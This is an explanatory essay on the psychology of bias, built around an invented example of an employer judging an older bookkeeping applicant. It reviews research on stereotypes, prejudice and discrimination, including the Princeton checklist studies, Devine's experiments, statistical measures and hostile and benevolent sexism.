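# Prejudice, stereotypes and discrimination, and the difference between blatant and subtle bias

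## Bias against social groups and its three parts

Bias against social groups is a systematic tendency to think about, feel about or treat people differently because of their sex, age, race, religion, nationality or other group membership. Social psychologists divide it into stereotypes, which are beliefs about a group; prejudice, which is a feeling towards a group or an evaluation of it; and discrimination, which is unequal treatment. The social psychologist Susan Fiske calls these cognitive, emotional and behavioural bias in *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a chapter of an online textbook from Noba. In ordinary speech, people use the three words almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about how to measure bias.

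In an invented example, Carter, who is 38, wants to hire a bookkeeper, and one of the applicants, Ruth, is 61. Carter believes that people of Ruth's age are slow to learn new software, which is a stereotype. He also feels impatient around older people and would rather not share an office with one, which is prejudice. He leaves Ruth off the shortlist but invites a 35-year-old with the same record, which is discrimination if he would have invited Ruth had she been younger. The definitions do not require the belief to cause the dislike or the dislike to cause the rejection, though this may sometimes happen.

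Suppose Carter holds only the belief. He expects older bookkeepers to struggle with software, but he is fond of older people, gives every applicant the same software test and shortlists them by their results. Ruth does well and gets an interview.

Or suppose that Carter has no opinion about what older workers can do but feels ill at ease with them. An earlier version of Fiske's chapter gives a similar example, in which people sometimes react badly to a group without knowing even a superficial reason to dislike it. If Carter notices his unease and relies only on the test scores, he is prejudiced but does not stereotype or discriminate.

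A person can also discriminate without holding the belief or the feeling. Carter might think well of older workers and enjoy their company, but refuse Ruth an interview because the owner of the firm has told him to interview nobody over 55 and he wants to keep his job. He has still discriminated against her because of her age. Any belief or dislike behind the order is the owner's, and even the owner may have none if the rule is an old one that nobody has thought about for years. Dovidio, Hewstone and colleagues (2010) note in *Prejudice, Stereotyping and Discrimination* that a law or policy can likewise put a group at a disadvantage without anybody intending it or noticing.

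Invented cases can only establish that the parts are separable. How often they separate among real employers is something that only measurement can settle.

### Categories, ingroups and outgroups

Carter has to place Ruth in the category "older people" before he can think, feel or act towards her as a member of it. A social category is a class of people who share a feature that others notice and use to sort them. Fiske compares this sorting with the way people group chairs and tables as furniture. Categories are useful even in unfamiliar situations. For example, a guest at their first Hindu wedding knows from the category "wedding" to dress up and offer congratulations. In *Stereotyping, Prejudice, and Discrimination at the Seam Between the Centuries* (2000), Fiske wrote that people detect one another's probable gender, race and age within milliseconds of meeting. Categorising someone is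 not yet bias in any of the three senses, because Carter can notice that Ruth is about sixty without it affecting what he thinks, feels or does.

Unlike someone sorting furniture, a person who sorts people into groups belongs to some of those groups. The groups a person belongs to are their ingroups, and the others are outgroups. The same individual can be in either, depending on how people are grouped. Ruth is in Carter's outgroup by age, but she is in his ingroup by hometown if they grew up in the same town.

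Bias can also form between groups that are neither old nor important. In a well-known study published in 1961, which Dovidio and colleagues describe, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his co-workers randomly divided twenty-two 12-year-old boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups, which the boys named the Eagles and the Rattlers. When the researchers had the groups compete at baseball, touch football and tug-of-war, the boys soon began calling their rivals cheaters and stinkers and raiding each other's cabins, stealing and damaging property. Relations improved a great deal when the researchers then set tasks that neither group could complete alone. The boys had shown stereotyping in their belief that the others cheated, prejudice in their contempt, and discrimination in their raids, all toward groups that had not existed before that summer.

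Bias does not always involve hostility to outsiders, though the words "ingroup" and "outgroup" can suggest that it does. Much of the bias that social psychologists find in experiments is mild favouritism towards the ingroup, with no open ill will to anyone else. Carter might bear Ruth no grudge but give an extra chance to the candidate who reminds him of himself. People can also be biased against their own group. The World Health Organization's *Ageing* (2025) defines ageism to include the stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination that people direct at themselves, and adds that children as young as four know their culture's stereotypes about age. If Ruth does not apply because she assumes she is too old to learn the software, she has absorbed the same belief as Carter.

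### Where the scheme came from

All three parts already appear in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), by the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport, which later researchers treat as the starting point of the field. Allport defined prejudice as an antipathy based on a faulty generalisation, so his definition combines a feeling with a belief. He defined discrimination separately, as denying people the equal treatment they may want.

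The division into three parts came from research on attitudes. An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a food, a policy or a group of people. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers infer it from how a person responds. Milton Rosenberg and Carl Hovland, who worked in a Yale research programme on persuasion, proposed that an attitude triggers three kinds of response: cognitive (thoughts and beliefs), affective (feelings) and behavioural (Rosenberg, Hovland and colleagues, 1960, *Attitudes organization and change*). Simply Psychology's *Components of Attitude* credits their model as the first formal version, intended to unite three previously separate lines of research. In this model, a person's attitude to cycling shows in their belief that cycling is healthy, their enjoyment of riding and their choice to cycle rather than take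 the bus.

In bias against social groups, the cognitive part corresponds to the stereotype, the affective part to prejudice and the behavioural part, roughly, to discrimination. Fiske's 1998 chapter in *The Handbook of Social Psychology* had these three words in its title, and she cites it in her textbook chapter for the claim that each part can occur without the others. Dovidio and colleagues use the same division in their 2010 overview, defining prejudice as an attitude that reflects an overall evaluation of a group, stereotypes as the characteristics people associate with the group, and discrimination as biased behaviour towards it.

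Discrimination does not fit perfectly as the behavioural component of an attitude. Dovidio and colleagues describe that component as a predisposition to act badly towards the group, whereas discrimination is the act itself. If Carter would turn down any older applicant but no older person ever applies, he has the predisposition but has not discriminated against anyone. He can also discriminate without the predisposition, as he does when he is only obeying the owner's rule.

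Some psychologists also use "prejudice" to cover all three parts. The clearest example is Rupert Brown's *Prejudice* (1995), which applies the word to derogatory beliefs, negative feelings and hostile or discriminatory behaviour towards members of a group, in any combination. Racism and sexism are then particular kinds of prejudice. Brown knew that the parts differ and need not be strongly related, but he kept one word for them because he thought social psychology had come to concentrate on what prejudiced people think and was neglecting what they feel and do. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020), a review of experiments that try to make people less prejudiced, likewise gives prejudice cognitive, affective and behavioural components.

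Brown's worry was reasonable, and the wide sense of "prejudice" does little harm in a book about the whole phenomenon, but it is a poor choice for measurement. In the wide sense, every version of Carter described so far is prejudiced, including the one who likes older people and the one who gives Ruth her interview. The narrow sense, in which prejudice is only the feeling or evaluation, lets us say which version of Carter a test has found.

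### Blatant and subtle bias

Each of the three parts, a belief, a feeling or an act, can be blatant or subtle, which gives six combinations. Blatant bias is open and recognisable, and the people who hold it are usually willing to admit it. Subtle bias can also have serious effects, but it is indirect, ambiguous, mixed in tone or automatic, and so hard to recognise, sometimes even for the person who has it.

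| | Blatant | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| **Stereotype** | Carter says that people over 60 cannot learn new software. | Carter praises older workers as kind and loyal, and takes it for granted that somebody younger should run the new system. |
| **Prejudice** | Carter says that he dislikes working with older people. | Carter sincerely says that age means nothing to him, but tenses up when Ruth walks in and blames a long day. |
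| **Discrimination** | Carter rejects every applicant over 55 and tells them why. | Carter interviews Ruth, but sits back, asks little and finishes early. |

The last cell is based on an example in Fiske's chapter. An interviewer with a negative view of women is distant with a female candidate without realising it, and the candidate performs worse as a result.

Whether bias appears blatant or subtle can depend on who observes it. Brown opens his book with a scene from *Black and White*, a 1987 BBC television documentary in which two reporters, Geoff Small, who is Black, and Tim Marshall, who is white, looked for housing and work with hidden cameras. In Bristol they viewed the same flat ten minutes apart. The landlord told Small that he would see everyone who came and then let them know. He told Marshall that he had put off a Black man who "might create problems", and he called himself "a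 bit of a racist". The bias was blatant to Marshall, but Small on his own would have had nothing to complain of, because the answer he received was polite and ordinary. Feelings can also be hard to read even when belief and conduct are plain. Within a few minutes, the landlord described Small as both a nice chap and a bit arrogant.

### Two statistics: r and d

Researchers who study bias report most of their results as one of two numbers. One is the correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores go together and runs from −1 to +1. On a graph of one set against the other, the points lie exactly on a rising straight line at +1 and on a falling one at −1. At 0, there is no straight-line relation.

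Five hypothetical employers fill in two questionnaires, one on the belief that older workers are slow and one on dislike of older people. Their belief scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their dislike scores, in the same order, are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both sets average 3. Multiplying each employer's distances from the two averages gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The largest total possible for scores with this spread is 10, so the correlation, *r*, is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8.

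Correlations between a psychological test and people's behavior are usually much lower. For example, if 100 employers score high on the belief questionnaire and 100 score low, and 60 of the high scorers and 40 of the low scorers reject Ruth, the correlation between belief and rejection is 0.2. Someone who used the questionnaire to predict each employer's decision would get 80 of the 200 wrong, compared with about 100 by tossing a coin.

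A correlation does not measure how much bias there is. If every employer's dislike score rose by two points, *r* would not change. A correlation also does not show which of two variables causes the other.

The standardised difference, written *d* and often called Cohen's *d*, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. For example, employers might rate many applications from 1 to 10, all identical except that half give the applicant's age as 35 and half as 61. If the younger applicants average 5.5, the older ones average 5.0, and the standard deviation in each group is 1, then *d* is 0.5. If the standard deviation were 2.5, the same half-point gap would give a *d* of only 0.2, because the gap would be smaller relative to the usual variation between ratings.

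If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average younger applicant scores higher than about 69 per cent of the older ones. The two groups' scores overlap heavily, but if the firm interviews only those who score above 7, it will interview about 67 of every 1,000 younger applicants and 23 of every 1,000 older ones. A moderate difference in average scores therefore makes younger applicants nearly three times as likely to get an interview.

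A single *d* can also combine different parts of bias. Paluck and colleagues took up to five outcomes from each of 418 experiments, including beliefs, emotions and behaviour, and averaged the *d* values into one figure per study. This fits their wide definition of prejudice and makes very different experiments comparable. But an average of 0.4 could come from a *d* of 0.8 on feelings and zero on behaviour, or the reverse. Paluck and colleagues cite several field experiments that resemble the second pattern, in which people's behaviour towards another group changed but their attitudes did not.

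## Stereotypes as beliefs about groups

A stereotype was a metal printing plate before the journalist Walter Lippmann gave the word its modern sense in 1922, when he wrote about the "pictures in our heads" through which people see the world. Carter's picture of people over 60 is a common stereotype that links the group with an attribute, slowness with new software. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) includes "Older employees struggle with technology" among its examples of stereotypes.

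A stereotype usually involves more than a group and an attribute. Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, add the people who hold the belief and the setting in which they hold it. Some stereotypes of Black Americans, for example, are widespread in the United States but not in South Asia. Davani and colleagues also warn that not every lopsided association is a stereotype, because someone who pictures a French king of the 1600s as white is right about history. This example relies on the assumption that a plain fact cannot be a stereotype, which has long been disputed.

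### What kind of generalisation a stereotype is

Carter could mean several things by "older bookkeepers are slow with new software". Suppose his firm tests 100 bookkeepers over 60 and 100 under 40, and finds that 30 of the older ones and 10 of the younger ones are slow.

If Carter means that all older bookkeepers are slow, he is making a universal claim, which a single quick one would refute, and the test found 70. If he means that most of them are slow, he is making a statistical claim, and the test refutes that too. But he may only mean that older bookkeepers are slow more often than younger ones, which is also a statistical claim, and the test supports it. Even if Ruth were the fastest bookkeeper in the country, that would not refute it. Refuting it would take a larger or more representative sample in which the gap disappeared.

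Carter's wording contains no "all", "most" or "more often". Philosophers and linguists call a sentence like this a generic, and it is hard to say what makes one true. "Mosquitoes carry disease" seems true although the great majority of mosquitoes carry none, while "Books are paperbacks" seems false even if most books are. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has argued that people accept a generic based on very few cases when the attribute is striking or dangerous.

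Ruth and the other quick bookkeepers don't disprove the belief in this form. A better objection would be that age doesn't cause the slowness. Suppose the firm offered its software course only to staff under 50, and the few older bookkeepers who took it anyway were slow no more often than the younger ones. The gap between 30 and 10 would still be real, but the firm's training policy would explain it. Carter would be wrong if he meant that age makes people slow, even though his statistics were right.

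Generics also seem to encourage people to think of a group as having a fixed inner nature, which psychologists call essentialism. Nelson and Olson (2024), in *Origin and Maintenance of Stereotypes and Prejudice*, describe an experiment by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek in which adults read four-year-olds picture books about an invented people called Zarpies. Some children heard generic sentences such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who heard the generic version were more likely to develop essentialist ideas about Zarpies.

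### The Princeton studies

The best-known attempt to record the content of stereotypes began at Princeton University in 1932. Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly, who published their results in 1933, gave 100 students a list of 84 adjectives and the names of ten ethnic and national groups. For each group, the students chose the adjectives they thought typical and then marked the five most typical. Gustave Gilbert repeated the exercise with 333 students in a study published in 1951, and Marvin Karlins, Thomas Coffman and Gary Walters did so with 150 in one published in 1969. All of these students were men and most were white. *Stereotyping by Omission* (Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, 2012) added 135 students from 2000 and 2007, just over half of them women and about a third not white.

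The table shows the percentage of students who chose each adjective as one of the five most typical of Black Americans. It lists the five adjectives students chose most often in 1932.

| Adjective | 1932 | 1950 | 1967 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstitious | 84 | 41 | 13 | 3 |
| Lazy | 75 | 31 | 26 | 11 |
| Happy-go-lucky | 38 | 17 | 27 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 38 | 24 | 11 | 9 |
| Musical | 26 | 33 | 47 | 20 |

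By the 2000s, the leading choices were "loud" (36 per cent), "loyal to family ties" (30 per cent) and "talkative" (22 per cent). Some other stereotypes changed much less. "Industrious" was one of the top two words for Germans in 1932, and it came first in the latest sample. The students' view of Americans became less favourable. The top choices were at first "industrious" and "intelligent", but by the 2000s they were "materialistic" and "individualistic", and 24 per cent chose "ignorant".

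Katz and Braly measured agreement by counting how many adjectives it took to cover half of all the choices. The count would have been 2.5 if every student had picked the same five words, and 42 if the choices had been spread evenly over the list. For Black Americans, it rose from 4.6 in 1932 to 12.0 in 1950. The average for all ten groups rose from 8.4 to 15.3 over the same period, when stereotypes seemed to be fading, but fell to 10.9 in 1967 as students came to agree again, often on kinder words.

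Bergsieker and colleagues doubt that the kinder words show a complete change of mind. They sorted the adjectives by whether they described warmth (such as "kind" or "cruel") or competence (such as "intelligent" or "lazy") and scored each from −2 for very unfavourable to +2 for very favourable. The competence words that students chose for Black Americans averaged −1.27 in 1932 and still −1.12 in 1967. In the 2000s the score was zero, because no competence word was popular enough to count. Students had mostly stopped mentioning competence, rather than replacing "lazy" and "ignorant" with "intelligent", which only 5 per cent chose.

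When Bergsieker and colleagues asked another 165 students to rate each group's competence from 1 to 5, Black Americans averaged 2.95 and the Japanese 4.44. A score of 2.95 is near the middle of the scale and not openly insulting, but the checklist had hidden this large gap. In another of their experiments, students described an imaginary acquaintance, Pat, who was kind but made unintelligent comments. They preferred to call Pat "nice" rather than "nice but stupid", and they left out the negative trait more often as the audience became more public. Tactful omission is therefore a plausible explanation for the Princeton trend, though Bergsieker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show from the historical data that stronger norms against prejudice caused it.

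In *Racial prejudice and racial stereotypes* (1935), Katz and Braly reported how 60 Princeton students ranked ten groups by how much they would like to associate with them. The students ranked Black Americans one place higher when asked for their private preferences rather than their public attitudes. It seems that social pressure led some of them to express less goodwill in public than they felt.

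### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

The checklist also doesn't show whether a student who ticks "superstitious" believes that Black Americans are superstitious or just knows that other people say so. Most people can describe stereotypes that they reject. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, based a theory on this difference between knowing a stereotype and believing it. She proposed that children learn their culture's stereotypes before they can question them, so everyone knows them equally well. In her theory, meeting a member of the group brings the stereotype to mind automatically, in prejudiced and unprejudiced people alike. Unprejudiced people differ in that they have formed other beliefs and make the effort to use them.

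Devine tested the theory in three experiments with white American students, whom she divided into high- and low-prejudice groups using a seven-item questionnaire about attitudes to Black Americans. In the first experiment, 40 students anonymously listed the content of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. The two groups gave much the same answers. Among the high-prejudice students, 80 per cent listed poverty, compared with 75 per cent of the low-prejudice students, and 60 per cent of each group listed aggression or toughness. Two judges could not reliably tell from the lists which group a student belonged to. With so few students, however, the experiment could have missed real differences. The high-prejudice group was 25 percentage points more likely to mention athletic ability, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

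The second experiment tested automatic activation. Devine flashed 100 words for 80 milliseconds each, away from the centre of the students' vision, and immediately covered each one with a jumble of letters. Separate groups of students who tried to guess or recognise the words almost always failed. Half of the 78 students in the main test were shown 80 words related to Black Americans or to stereotypes about them, and the other half were shown 20. None of the words directly concerned hostility.

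The students then read a story about a man called Donald that did not mention his race. Donald does things that could seem hostile, such as refusing to pay his rent until his flat is repainted. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who were shown 80 of the related words rated him 7.52 for hostility, compared with 6.87 for those who were shown 20. The high- and low-prejudice groups did not differ significantly in how much the words affected them.

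In the third experiment, 67 students anonymously wrote down their own thoughts about Black Americans, and this time the groups differed sharply. High-prejudice students mostly listed negative traits, while low-prejudice students mostly expressed ideas such as equality between Black and white people. Sixty per cent of the high-prejudice students mentioned hostility or violence, compared with 9 per cent of the low-prejudice students.

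The first and third experiments provide good evidence that people can know a stereotype without endorsing it. The claim that the stereotype comes to mind equally strongly in everyone rests on the second experiment, which is weaker. Devine used two different word lists, and with one of them the effect was slightly reversed among low-prejudice students. A more basic problem is that the flashed words included "lazy", "poor" and "welfare" as well as names for the group. Such words might make anybody think worse of Donald, whether or not the group's name alone would bring the stereotype to mind.

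Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised Devine's evidence on several grounds and designed a method to avoid its shortcomings. In 1997, Lorella Lepore and Rupert Brown directly tested the effect of Devine's word choice. When they flashed words that named or evoked the group but left out the negative stereotypes, high-prejudice people formed a worse impression of the person they read about, and low-prejudice people did not. When they included the stereotypes, high- and low-prejudice people both reacted much as Devine's students had.

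Evidence also suggests that people can sometimes keep a stereotype from coming to mind when they have a reason to. In *Reactions to a Black Professional*, Sinclair and Kunda (1999) found that participants who wanted to think well of a Black professional because he had praised them inhibited the stereotype of Black people, especially if they were more prejudiced. Stereotypes therefore seem easier to avoid than Devine's theory implied.

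The difference between knowing a stereotype and believing it affects how to interpret the Princeton studies. Devine and a colleague later asked students at the University of Wisconsin separately about the cultural stereotype of Black people and about their own beliefs. The students described a consistent and negative stereotype, and those high and low in prejudice knew it equally well. The researchers concluded that the Princeton students had probably been reporting their personal beliefs. If so, the checklist measured a change in what students believed, or were willing to say they believed, while the stereotype itself remained common knowledge.

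The original instructions can be read either way, so the old data cannot settle the matter. Ash, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes*, again measured knowledge and belief separately, and found that the content of stereotypes about Black people had shifted and become more varied. The checklist's 1930s vocabulary is another weakness, and Gallagher (2021) has updated the list for groups in America today.

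### Why an uncommon trait can become the stereotype

None of these studies explains why one attribute rather than another becomes attached to a group. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer offer an answer in *Stereotypes* (2016). They propose that the traits that come to mind are the ones that best distinguish a group from others, which need not be the ones that most of its members have. They call this representativeness, and define it as a ratio:

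representativeness = P(trait given group) ÷ P(trait given others)

If 10 per cent of a group and 1 per cent of everyone else have red hair, the ratio is 10. If 50 per cent of the group and 85 per cent of everyone else have dark hair, the ratio is about 0.6. People will therefore tend to picture a member of the group with red hair, although dark hair is five times as common in the group.

Guessing that a redhead belongs to the group would also usually be wrong. If the group makes up 1 per cent of a population of 100,000, its 1,000 members include 100 redheads and the other 99,000 people include 990, so only about one redhead in eleven belongs to the group.

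For Carter's bookkeepers, the ratio for slowness is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. Suppose 90 per cent of the older bookkeepers and 60 per cent of the younger ones stay with the firm for at least five years. The ratio for loyalty is 1.5, so Carter is more likely to think of older bookkeepers as slow than as loyal, although 70 per cent of them are quick and 90 per cent are loyal. The result depends on the comparison group. If he compared them with older accountants, 30 per cent of whom were also slow, the ratio for slowness would be 1 and slowness would not stand out.

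Bordalo and colleagues argue that people exaggerate real differences between groups, so that many stereotypes have a "kernel of truth". In political surveys, for example, Americans knew which way liberals and conservatives differed but overestimated how far apart they were.

The theory does not cover every stereotype. If a trait is as common in a group as elsewhere, the ratio is 1 and there is no difference to exaggerate. Yet many Europeans in the fourteenth century believed that Jews were poisoning wells, a belief with no real difference behind it. The Princeton students of 1932 described Turks as cruel, though few of them can have known any Turks.

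### Whether stereotypes are false by definition

Many early researchers assumed that stereotypes were mistaken. Stuart Rice, for example, titled a 1926 article *"Stereotypes": A Source of Error in Judging Human Character*. He quoted a study in which psychology students ranked portraits by how intelligent the sitters looked. The philosophers Condillac and Comte came near the bottom, and good-looking but ordinary teachers often ranked above the great thinkers.

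The philosopher Lawrence Blum defends a more careful version of this view in *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004). He starts from ordinary usage, in which calling something a stereotype is a criticism. He takes the criticism to be that the generalisation is false or misleading and that the person who holds it is largely resistant to evidence against it. Carter would fit this description if he met one quick older bookkeeper after another and called each an exception. Someone who accurately says that women are on average shorter than men, and who would change their mind if measurements showed otherwise, does not hold a stereotype on Blum's account.

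Erin Beeghly defends a neutral definition in *What Is a Stereotype? What Is Stereotyping?* (2015). In her view, to stereotype someone is to judge or treat them through a concept of their group, whether or not that concept is accurate.

Defenders of the neutral definition can challenge each step of Blum's argument. Ordinary usage is less uniform than his argument requires. A passenger who gives up his seat to a white-haired stranger is relying on a stereotype of old people, and one can say so without criticising him. Resistance to evidence is a poor test because it is a feature of the person, not the belief. Two employers may both say that older workers are slow, though only one would change his mind if test results showed otherwise. On Blum's definition, perhaps only the other employer holds a stereotype, but a questionnaire asking whether older workers are slow could not tell them apart.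 The neutral definition also leaves open when stereotyping is wrong, a question Beeghly takes up in *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025).

Defenders of Blum's definition can reply that a neutral one gives up a useful word for a particular fault, and that his covers misleading generalisations as well as false ones. "Older bookkeepers are slow" would mislead people if the speaker left out that the firm had refused to train them, even if the statistics were correct. This is fair, but a researcher would then have to know why a difference exists before deciding whether a belief about it was a stereotype.

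The psychologist Lee Jussim has a different objection to the idea that stereotypes are false by definition. He argues that if the word covers every belief about a group, not all stereotypes can be false, because the belief that two groups differ and the belief that they do not cannot both be wrong. If it covers only false beliefs, he argues, researchers must show that a belief is false before they call it a stereotype, which they have rarely done.

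Jussim has also collected studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with outside evidence. In a 1978 study, Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt asked several groups, including students and members of a church choir, what percentage of Black Americans and of all Americans had finished high school, and similar questions. Their answers followed the census figures fairly well and tended to understate the real differences, whereas Bordalo and colleagues describe exaggeration. Jussim and his co-workers report that, across many studies of race and gender, beliefs and evidence often correlate above 0.5, which is high for social psychology. They acknowledge that beliefs about national character have matched the evidence much less well.

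These results refute the claim that stereotypes are always inaccurate, but correlations can make stereotypes look more accurate than they are. A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so someone who guesses 40, 50 and 60 per cent for three groups whose true figures are 10, 20 and 30 still gets a perfect 1. Some of the studies address this problem by also measuring the size of the errors. Many of the highest correlations come from averaging the guesses of a whole sample, which cancels out individual mistakes, so a typical person's guesses are less accurate than the average.

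Researchers can also check a belief only when good outside evidence exists. The census records who finished high school, but not who is treacherous or lazy. And someone can know the exact size of a difference but be wrong about its cause, as Carter would be if he attributed the effects of the training policy to age.

The neutral definition is more practical for measurement because it lets researchers first record what people believe about a group, then find out separately whether the belief is true and how firmly people hold it.

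### An accurate average and a fair judgement

Even an accurate belief about a group can be a poor guide to one of its members. Suppose Carter is right that 30 per cent of older bookkeepers and 10 per cent of younger ones are slow with new software. If he assumes from Ruth's age that she is slow, he has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong.

It becomes even less useful once he knows something about Ruth herself. Suppose that 90 per cent of quick workers and 10 per cent of slow ones pass the firm's software test. Out of 100 older applicants, 63 of the 70 quick ones and 3 of the 30 slow ones will pass, so 3 of the 66 who pass are slow, or about 4.5 per cent. Out of 100 younger applicants, 81 of the 90 quick ones and 1 of the 10 slow ones will pass, so 1 of the 82 who pass is slow, or about 1.2 per cent. The gap between the age groups in the share of slow workers is therefore about three percentage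 points among those who pass, compared with 20 among all applicants.

Someone going strictly by the numbers might say that three points are still worth having, and that Carter should prefer the younger of two applicants who pass. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The objection is that Ruth passed the same test as her rival and would lose the job because of how other people her age perform, which she cannot control. But people do not object to every use of group averages. Many accept that car insurers charge young drivers more, partly because insurers have little other information about someone who has just learned to drive, whereas Carter can give Ruth a test.

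## Prejudice as feeling and evaluation

Whether Carter is prejudiced, in the narrow sense, depends on how he feels about older people and how highly he thinks of them. Psychologists usually start from Gordon Allport's definition of prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". *The Origins of Prejudice* notes that Allport was defining ethnic prejudice specifically, but his definition became the standard one for prejudice in general. *Prejudice as a Social Attitude* (2025), introductory course notes from Le Moyne College, still explains it word by word.

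Allport's definition requires that a person dislike a group, that the dislike rest on a generalisation about it, that the generalisation be faulty, and that the person be unwilling to give it up. The last two conditions are much older than Allport. Jarrett (2010) quotes the critic William Hazlitt, who wrote in 1830 that prejudice meant judging a question without examining it properly and then keeping to the opinion whatever the evidence. Allport used these conditions to distinguish prejudice from hostility that a group has earned. He did not call most Americans' hostility to the Nazi leaders during the Second World War prejudice, because there was plenty of evidence of what the Nazis were doing.

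The requirement that dislike rest on a generalisation is hard to defend. Carter might feel uneasy around older people without holding any opinion about them, and he would still seem prejudiced. *On Prejudice* (Vinten, 2025) retells one of Allport's own examples, which suggests that the belief can come after the feeling. A white truck driver in Rhodesia passed some Africans who were idle and muttered that they were lazy. A few hours later he saw Africans singing as they heaved two-hundred-pound sacks onto a truck, and he called them savages. He remained contemptuous even though his complaint had changed with the evidence.

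### Affection as a form of prejudice

In 1996, the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske challenged the first condition, antipathy, by describing sexism as a mixture of hostility and warmth in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*. In their theory, men hold more power than women almost everywhere but also depend on them for love and family life. Power encourages hostility towards women who compete for it, while dependence encourages a protective affection for women who keep to traditional roles. They called these attitudes hostile sexism and benevolent sexism. "Benevolent" describes how the attitude feels to the person who has it.

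Their questionnaire has 22 statements, 11 for each attitude, and people rate their agreement from 0 to 5. Glick and Fiske explain in *Hostile and benevolent sexism* that both attitudes concern power, differences between the sexes, and sexuality. The table paraphrases one statement for each attitude.

| | Hostile | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Women try to get control over men. | Men should protect women. |
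| **Differences** | Women make too much of their problems at work. | Women have a finer moral sense than men. |
| **Sexuality** | Women enjoy leading men on and then refusing them. | A man is incomplete without a woman he loves. |

People who score high on hostile sexism also tend to score high on benevolent sexism, so the two attitudes are not simply opposites. The correlation is moderate among individuals and much stronger among countries. When Glick, Fiske and colleagues compared 19 countries in 2000, the correlation between the countries' average scores was close to 0.9. A person can easily hold one attitude without the other, but in countries where hostile sexism is common, benevolent sexism is nearly always common too.

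Surveys of 29,518 people in 62 countries between 2018 and 2020 found the same pattern with a shorter, six-statement questionnaire. Countries with higher averages on either scale were more accepting of violence by husbands and partners. Benevolent sexism was associated with fewer women in paid work and a wider gap between women's and men's housework. Men's hostile sexism was also associated with fewer women in paid work, but hostile sexism did not predict the housework gap. Most respondents were students, and the countries differ in many other ways, so these correlations cannot show that the attitudes cause the inequality.

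In experiments published in 2011, Julia Becker and Stephen Wright found that exposing women to benevolent sexism made them less willing to act against inequality, while exposing them to hostile sexism made them more willing. Women also reject hostile statements more firmly than benevolent ones. In some of the countries where men are most hostile, women agree with the benevolent statements more than men do. Glick and Fiske compare this to a protection racket, because the threat from men makes men's promise of protection more attractive.

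Someone could object that a warm attitude is still not a prejudice. In ordinary speech, a man who likes women and wishes them well is not prejudiced against them, and if his ideas about them are old-fashioned, "paternalism" already describes that. Sibley and Barlow (2016), in *An Introduction to the Psychology of Prejudice*, reply that patronising attitudes are remarkably good at maintaining inequality. They agree with three earlier psychologists who called antipathy "Allport's most fundamental blindspot". But the harm an attitude does cannot settle what kind of attitude it is, because things that are not feelings, such as a badly drafted pension law, can also keep women poor.

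A better reply is that the warmth is conditional. In *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World*, Brinkerhoff (2025) draws on the philosopher Kate Manne to argue that a man can be sincerely loving towards women who keep to their expected roles and still want women kept in their place. His animosity appears only when a woman steps outside her role. On this account, the affection and the hostility come from the same attitude, which would also help explain why the two scales correlate.

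Liking a group is also only one way of thinking well of it. In *Bad but Bold*, Glick, Lameiras and colleagues (2004) surveyed 8,360 people in 16 countries about men, and found that people saw men less favourably than women but as more powerful. A single scale from bad to good would rank women above men without showing this difference in perceived power. Similarly, Carter may like older workers more than younger ones but respect them less.

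The objection has some force against the questionnaire. A statement that women have a finer moral sense is a belief about women, and a statement that men should protect them is a rule for men, so neither expresses a feeling. A high benevolent score therefore shows that a person accepts certain ideas about women, but researchers need a separate question to find out whether he also feels warmly towards them.

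### Preference without hostility

Defining prejudice as antipathy also leaves out people who favour their own group but have nothing against anyone else. Researchers often measure feelings with a "thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Suppose Carter gives people his own age 80 and older people 60. He feels warmly towards both groups, but if he has one job to offer and lets his feelings decide, he will turn down Ruth, who is older, for someone his own age, just as he would if he had rated the groups 60 and 40.

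*The Social Neuroscience of Prejudice* (Amodio and Cikara, 2020) is inconsistent about such cases. It formally defines prejudice as a negative evaluation of a group that extends to its members, which would exclude Carter, but its opening paragraph also applies the word to a preference for one's own group, which would include him. The paper also suggests that the ingroup may matter more than the outgroup in how people think about groups. In one brain-scanning study, Cikara and colleagues used patterns of activity from people thinking about Democrats and Republicans to identify whether they were thinking about teammates or rivals in a laboratory contest. The method worked mostly because it recognised the ingroup. This is evidence about how people sort others into groups, and does not show that they like their own group more than they dislike the other.

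If the word "prejudice" always implied blame, it would not fit every such preference. Most parents love their own children more than other people's, and few people would want them to stop. An employer choosing between applicants has a duty to be impartial that a parent caring for a child does not. Such duties help determine whether a preference is wrong, but Carter's 20-degree preference exists either way.

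### Whether a prejudiced belief can be reasonable

Allport counted a mistaken judgement as a prejudice only if it was "inflexible". If a person would correct it on learning new facts, he called it a prejudgement. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a similar account in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where prejudice involves a judgement that a person makes or keeps without proper regard to the evidence. In the cases that most concern her, people resist the evidence because of an ethically bad emotional investment in the belief, and they are usually to blame for it.

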